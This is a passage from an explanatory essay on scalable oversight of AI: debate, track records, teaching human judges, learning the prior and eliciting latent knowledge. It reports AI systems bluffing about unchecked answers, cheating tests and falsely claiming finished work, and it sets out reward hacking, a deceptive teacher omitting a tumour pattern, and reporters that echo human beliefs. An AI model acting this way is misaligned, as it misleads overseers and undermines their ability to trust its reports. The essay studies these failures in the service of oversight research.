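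That decision may require the skill the judge lacks, because knowing which features of a mammogram matter is a large part of reading one. The judge can apply the record without making that decision if the hospital picked this patient at random from the same queue as the 300, but must still take into account how common cancer is in that queue. However, a patient whose diagnosis is being debated is no longer a random pick, as the disagreement with the radiologist showed.

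A track record can make a claim decomposable for the untrained judge, but that claim is about how probable a tumour is in patients like this one, and the intuition itself is still not decomposable. The judge now has to ask whether the network's skill extends to this case, rather than whether the patch looks malignant. This is often an improvement, because an untrained judge can understand some reasons for doubt, such as a new scanner or a much younger patient.

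The argument also needs someone to supply the outcomes, so a debater could not use it to show that a contract is fair. The closest available track record would be on other questions, such as whether the AI's proofs pass a checker, and the second claim would then have to connect fairness with mathematics.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

In *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase contrasts two ways of training an AI on work that people can't evaluate well. One, scalable oversight, improves the evaluation. The other trains on imperfect labels or easier questions and relies on the AI to "just generalize correctly".

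Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so AIs may have learned to write well from human feedback. Their skill at writing therefore may not show that generalisation works, although people sometimes cite it as evidence because no program can mark an essay. The paper gives a harder case, in which developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI could predict their results perfectly and still be bad at designing experiments. Nobody could measure how well its skill carried over without some way to evaluate the experiments it designed.

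An experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov, published in November 2026 as *Honesty Is a Race*, shows how training can make an AI less honest about what a checker can't confirm. They trained small language models to say whether a program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the program failed, and a checker tested that input. A model that answered "correct" got the reward without any check, because in practice tests can't show that a program has no bugs.

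Suppose answering "correct" always earns a reward of 0.8 and a valid counterexample earns 1. One of Bottman and Oblomkov's models started out giving valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts. When it saw a buggy program, an honest attempt would therefore earn 0.735 on average, less than the 0.8 it would get for bluffing. They predicted that honesty would survive whenever the honest attempt had the higher average reward. They tested this in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run above that threshold ended with honesty collapsing. Honesty collapsed in many runs below it, though in some the model's ability to find evidence improved quickly enough for honesty to recover.

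A judge who looked only at the checked answers could miss the collapse, because every counterexample a model offers can be valid even while it bluffs about most buggy programs. In one of the logic settings, a simple probe could still recover the right answer from the network's internal activity after the model had stopped giving it. Rewarding honesty too much caused the opposite mistake. When an honest attempt earned three times the reward of a bluff, both programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

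Larger models also make unsupported claims when nobody seems likely to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026 in which models were given impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. *K-Bench* (2026), which measures how AI agents handle real scientific requests, found overclaiming in 6.4% of assessments for one model and 68.2% for another. Two models with nearly identical overall scores had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%, so an AI's general ability is a poor guide to whether its unchecked claims are true.

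Pfau is more optimistic about the starting point. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, he wrote that experience with current models gives strong reason to expect them to "generalise usably from verifiable domains to looser questions", such as which experiment to run next. Debate would then only have to make this generalisation more reliable, and its practical value would depend on how much training that takes. This is a much lower standard than proving that the judge always reaches the right verdict. But the judge's verdicts on loose questions would still have to favour the truth on balance, and an untrained judge looking at mammograms may do no better than chance.

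Experiments on checkable tasks give some support to the idea that debate improves training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared two ways of training models on mathematics with an AI judge. When a single model was trained to maximize the judge's rewards, its rewards kept rising but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, both rewards and accuracy rose. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found that picking the arguments that scored best with a weaker judge made answers more accurate in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. But picking the best arguments for both sides worked no better than picking them for one side against a fixed critic, which is evidence against the contest itself producing the benefit.

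In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also used verifiable tasks for the first full attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. None of these three experiments measured whether debate makes an AI more reliable on questions whose answers nobody can check.

By 2026, Pfau had become more worried, arguing in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that "generalisation to good judgments is getting less likely". Mathematicians explain their proofs as well as writing them, so human writing shows AIs how checkable work relates to good judgment. Once AIs go beyond what people can do, there will be fewer such examples, and training will depend more on what raters happen to prefer. Developers also can't easily isolate the uncheckable parts of a task. An AI that writes a research program makes dozens of small judgments along the way, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention.

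The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent, wants to find "principled reasons" for confidence that good behaviour in situations developers control will carry over to those they can't. In the absence of such a theory, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AIs on research projects that finished after the AIs' training data ends. The AI would judge questions that were open when the project began, and the experimenters would already know the answers. This reverses Goldman's eclipse, because the answer is already exoteric for the judge when the AI predicts it. The test can only include questions that someone has since answered.

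## Teaching the judge or extracting what the AI has learned

A track record lets a judge rely on a skill without having it. Some researchers instead want to close the gap between the judge and the AI. They could teach the judge the skill, so that an argument can end in questions the judge can answer. Or they could extract what the AI has learned, either as text that people can read or as honest answers to their questions.

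### A one-minute lesson

Egg producers want to know a chick's sex within hours of hatching to avoid paying to feed males. The difference shows in a bump the size of a pinhead, which professionals take years to master reading. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) notes that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide.

*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) found that a large part of the skill of sexing chicks can be written on one page. Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without seeing what distinguished the sexes. He and Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw a bump that was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they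 showed him a sketch.

They tested the rule on 36 people with no experience. Everyone classified the 18 pictures, and then half spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet. Everyone then classified the pictures again in a different order.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

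After the lesson, the novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

The novices had not become better than the professionals. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had worked from pictures before. With a live bird, they can squeeze the bump and watch it change shape. At work, the professionals are right more than 98% of the time. They estimated that they had reached 95% within a few months, and they spent the following years learning rare types in which the simple contrast is hard to see. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct answer and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything.

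Even so, an expert's inability to explain a skill is weak evidence that nobody can explain it. None of the professionals remembered being shown a simple diagram during training. In Collins's terms, much of their knowledge was untold rather than untellable. With the lesson, a debate about whether a chick is male could end on the leaf question "is this bump round?", which most people can answer, instead of asking a novice to judge the chick's sex directly.

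The rule works because people already see the difference between round and flat from almost any angle. Biederman and Shiffrar accept that some skills may have no such contrast, so learners have to combine many cues or match each case to remembered examples. Radiology may be one of these skills, because undergraduates still did little better than chance after Raat and colleagues taught them the common signs of abnormality.

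### Letting an AI write the lesson

Biederman and Shiffrar needed a cooperative expert and some luck. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the rule. They studied how tutors respond when a child makes a mistake in mathematics. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, real tutoring conversations with replies from both novices and experts, and had it write a guide from those.

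They then asked novices to reply to pupils' mistakes. About 90 novices used each guide, and a similar number used none. The guide that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations brought novices' scores closer to the experts' than the guide based on the experts' own account did. This supports Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, and suggests that a third party can sometimes put that knowledge into words.

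However, GPT-4o also scored the replies on how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Cho and colleagues compared its ratings with those of experienced tutors. They found that the guide mainly captured how experts communicate. No pupils saw the replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have learned more.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In oversight, people need to learn a skill the AI already has. The best example so far of this kind of teaching comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in the program that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

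AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers. In other words, there is a list of weights, v, for which the weighted sum of the activations is higher when the concept is more present. They could find such a list without knowing what the concept was, because AlphaZero considers many lines of play before it picks one. They compared the line it chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a v with as few large weights as possible that satisfied

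v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every move t

Here z<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations along the chosen line and z<sup>−</sup> for those along a worse one. If AlphaZero chose the line because it increases something, such as the activity of its pieces, v should represent that increase. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the results were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the candidates had to pass two tests:

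- *Teachability.* Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Novelty.* They checked whether v could be reconstructed more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

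The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

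Nobody explained the concepts to the grandmasters or told them which puzzles shared one. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from another square, which provoked Black into moving a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind this puzzle but warn that their words may not fully capture it. The grandmasters seem to have learned the concept the way Polanyi described, by working out what the examples had in common.

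Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Each grandmaster saw different concepts, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The tests on the earlier version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and that version learned more from the concept's positions than from random ones.

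The choice of pupils matters even more for oversight. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn these ideas. A weak player like the one in the second deception chess game might learn nothing from the same puzzles. The researchers also taught only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so the results don't show how much of what AlphaZero knows people could learn.

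Go provides some evidence that people can learn from AI on a larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human players improved after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat a leading professional in 2016. It adds that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English, which should make learning from them easier. But a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for a move.

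### New words for machine concepts

If people lack a concept, they probably also lack a word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) therefore proposes coining new words. It assumes that people and machines categorize the world differently, so a familiar word can mislead. For example, in 2017 OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would remind people that the unit probably doesn't track exactly what they mean by sentiment.

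Hewitt and his co-authors think that long descriptions in existing words would stifle communication, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, though they accept that existing words may be able to describe anything, given enough of them. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". They acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't explain it. A debater who used a new word would still have to teach the judge what it meant.

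In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried having the model explain the word. They added a new word to Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only the word's internal representation, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples paired requests containing the word with the kind of answer it was meant to describe, such as a single sentence. Then they asked Gemma what the word meant. To check its description, they replaced the word in the request with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

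They did this for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in Gemma's answers. Gemma's long descriptions of them produced 83%, and its best one-word synonyms 39%.

Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. People don't use "lack" to ask for brevity, but requests for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same requests cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. So a description can pass a test on models and still be meaningless to a human judge.

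The same problem arises when an AI names concepts in bulk. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of over 33,000 concepts named by a language model, and warns that such a model might give fluent names to statistical patterns that match nothing people recognise. Its remedy is to compare the names with ones that people choose independently from the same evidence. This works best for concepts that people already have. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most research on interpreting networks concentrates on these familiar concepts, although the judge most needs help with unfamiliar ones.

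### Who checks the teacher?

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models teach people through conversation. The model would work out what a person already understands and aim each lesson slightly beyond that. For example, a chess program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and design puzzles to suit. Kim and colleagues concede that this approach relies on a cooperative model and may not suit a deceptive one. They suggest questioning a deceptive model while researchers alter its internal workings, since it would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes it didn't choose.

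An honest teacher can also be wrong. In the AlphaZero study, a move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so if one of AlphaZero's ideas had been a mistake, the grandmasters could have learned the mistake and still scored higher. The chick-sexing test didn't have this weakness because a chick's sex doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a test closer to the chick-sexing one, which checks whether scientists who have learned from an AI can predict observations, solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

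Even this test can miss a deliberate omission. Suppose one tumour in 50 has a certain pattern, and the AI teaches the judge that the pattern is harmless. A judge who learned everything else perfectly would find 98% of tumours and look like an excellent reader. In a later debate about a patch with this pattern, the judge would confidently rule for the wrong side. A rival AI could expose the omission by pointing to biopsies of such patches, but only if the hospital had done some.

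Lessons about fairness or morality are harder to check because there is no test like a biopsy to confirm the answer. They also cause a problem for the theorems that use H, which define the right answer as whatever H would say. Teaching changes what H would say, so an AI that chooses the lesson has some control over what counts as correct. The soundness guarantee would then apply to the new answer just as it did to the old one.

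### Searching for a text that people can use

Developers could avoid relying on the AI's choice of lesson by searching for the lesson that works best. This is the idea behind Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), which Beth Barnes explains in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. The aim is to answer questions as people would if they had studied all the data the AI learned from.

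Barnes's example is a set of labelled photos of dogs, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The developers want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky". This rule is perfect on the first set and fails on the second. Barnes's procedure is as follows:

1. Consider many possible texts, z, that explain how to label the photos. One might describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.
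2. Ask people how plausible each text is, before they look at the photos.
3. Ask people how likely each label in the first set would be if the text were true.
4. Choose the text with the highest total score:

   log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z)

5. Give this text to people, have them label some photos from the second set, and train a model to imitate them on the rest.

People could never score enough texts and photos themselves, so models learn to imitate their judgments in steps 2 and 3, and people keep checking samples. The first term in the score is the human prior, and the second measures how well the text predicts the data. "Huskies have white pixels below them" predicts the first set as well as "huskies look like wolves" does, but people find it much less plausible, so it scores lower.

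The same method might catch the network that learned to recognise one hospital's scanner. A person who read "a small mark in the corner of the image indicates cancer" would object, even if they had never studied a mammogram.

The last step is meant to avoid training on easy questions and hoping that good behaviour carries over to hard ones. People use the text to generalise from the first set of photos to the second, so the model only has to imitate them on the kind of photo it will actually label. The developers can check the model by asking people about a random sample.

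### A dictionary instead of a skill

In the Klingon example, z would be a dictionary and a grammar. People can't score it on its translations, because nobody speaks both languages, but they can score it on how well it helps them predict the Klingon text.

A much smaller language shows how. Suppose it has two words for the weather, "rel" and "dus", and two for the state of the streets, "nim" and "bok". Out of ten notes that begin with "rel", nine continue with "nim" and one with "bok". Compare three dictionaries:

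| Dictionary | rel | dus | nim | bok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rain | sun | wet | dry |
| B | rain | sun | dry | wet |
| C | sun | rain | dry | wet |

An English speaker knows that streets are usually wet when it rains and dry when it's sunny. Suppose they put the chance at 90% in both cases. With dictionary A, they give the ten notes a probability of 0.9<sup>9</sup> × 0.1. With B, they expect "bok" after "rel", so the probability is 0.1<sup>9</sup> × 0.9. The notes are therefore 9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 million, times as likely under A as under B, and the speaker can work this out from ordinary knowledge of rain, although nobody has translated a sentence.

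Dictionary C predicts these notes exactly as well as A, and people would find it equally plausible. More text might distinguish them, for example if "rel" often appears near a word that other passages show to mean "umbrella". In a whole library, many such clues would probably count against a false dictionary.

Once the search has chosen a dictionary, people can use it to translate new sentences or to judge the model's translations. The honest debater that couldn't identify which sentences it had learned a word from no longer needs to cite them, because the search has already combined the evidence from the whole library.

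But some texts predict well without explaining anything. The rule "nine times out of ten, 'nim' follows 'rel'" is true and plausible, but it doesn't help a translator. A short dictionary should score better than an enormous list of such rules, as long as people consider longer lists less likely. But if much of the model's fluency consists of patterns that can't be summarized more briefly, the best-scoring text may be mostly a list.

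### When the text is too long or nobody can write it

A text that contained everything a model knows about a language could be enormous. If it filled 100,000 pages, reading it at two minutes a page would take more than 3,000 hours. Barnes hopes that debate, or AIs that help people by breaking up the task, could find the relevant passages for a reader. Judging whether the whole text is plausible is harder to divide up, because entries that look sensible separately may contradict each other. Searching for a good text is also difficult, because there is no way to improve a long text that is as simple as making many small adjustments to a network's weights.

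Barnes thinks a bigger problem is that some knowledge may be too hard to convey efficiently in words. Even with dogs, a few photos probably teach people more than a description does. It is much less clear what would help with protein folding, which people have no natural ability to perceive.

She therefore suggests that z could be a neural network with notes about what its parts do, such as that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears. She imagines a blind person labelling the photos. With text alone, this person would have to follow instructions for calculating edges and shapes from individual pixels, whereas with the annotated network they could read that it had detected floppy ears and a fluffy coat. Similarly, a judge with no training in reading mammograms could rely on the network to detect the relevant features and check how it combined them.

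The notes have to be true, however. A note that labelled the snow detector a husky detector would fit the first set of photos perfectly. People who know what a husky is might catch this mistake by noticing that the supposed husky detector takes no input from the parts that detect ears, tails and fur. But if part of a network responds to a feature of tumours that nobody has a name for, people may be able to write only that this part is usually active when the patch is malignant. That note would give the judge a track record for the part, but wouldn't help the judge understand the feature.

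*Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses issues that Irving raised in a follow-up, *Learning the smooth prior*. One difficulty is that an AI may act on things it sees or knows that its readable text leaves out. In a comment on those notes, Irving says this could still be safe if either the difference between what people and the model see is smaller than the available safety margins, or developers find a way to make the model act only on knowledge that people can read. He thinks the second would need something like a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

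### A reporter that repeats what the judge believes

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report what it knows, including things that people can't check. The AI doesn't have to explain itself. In the vault example, it only has to say whether the diamond is still there. This could help with knowledge that no argument can convey to the judge. An AI that recognises a tumour could just say so, if developers had good reason to believe it was being honest.

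*Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes training a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that reads the network's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. The developers train it on questions they can answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of reporter this might produce. A "direct translator" reports what the network represents. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they can see, and gives that as its answer. If someone takes the diamond and replaces the camera's picture of the vault with an old recording, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it's there.

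If the developers are right about every training question, an honest reporter and a simulator earn the same rewards, so training can't separate them. Friedl and colleagues prove that such training can't guarantee honesty. They also prove a stronger result about developers who make mistakes. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that does as well as possible in training must be a simulator. Suppose the developers answer 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong because they don't know about regression to the mean. An honest reporter earns 980 rewards and a simulator earns all 1,000. So a judge with an unnoticed knowledge gap trains the AI to give answers that match the judge's mistakes.

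Developers could remove this pressure by discarding doubtful questions, but only if they knew which questions to doubt. Even then, training couldn't tell the two reporters apart. The theorems cover methods that judge an AI by its behaviour, so researchers have also looked inside networks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work that found patterns in a model's activity that indicate whether a statement is true. But people would correctly judge almost every statement that researchers can use to test such a pattern, so the pattern may instead indicate what people would believe.

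*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using bad evaluations by training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. Developers then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve, hoping the model has learned how evaluations change as evaluators improve. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate. It might give the true answer, or one that would satisfy an evaluator who is more careful than the others but shares their blind spots.

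As of 2026, nobody has a training method that guarantees an honest reporter. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers test methods on models with deliberately hidden knowledge, where the right answer is known. These tests would show whether a method can recover facts that people understand. Their theorems assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. They point out that without this assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. The untrained judge and the AI can both understand the question "Does this patient have cancer?" But if the AI's prediction depends on some property of the tissue that no human has thought of, the judge doesn't know how to ask about it, and the AI may have no honest way to describe it in the judge's words.
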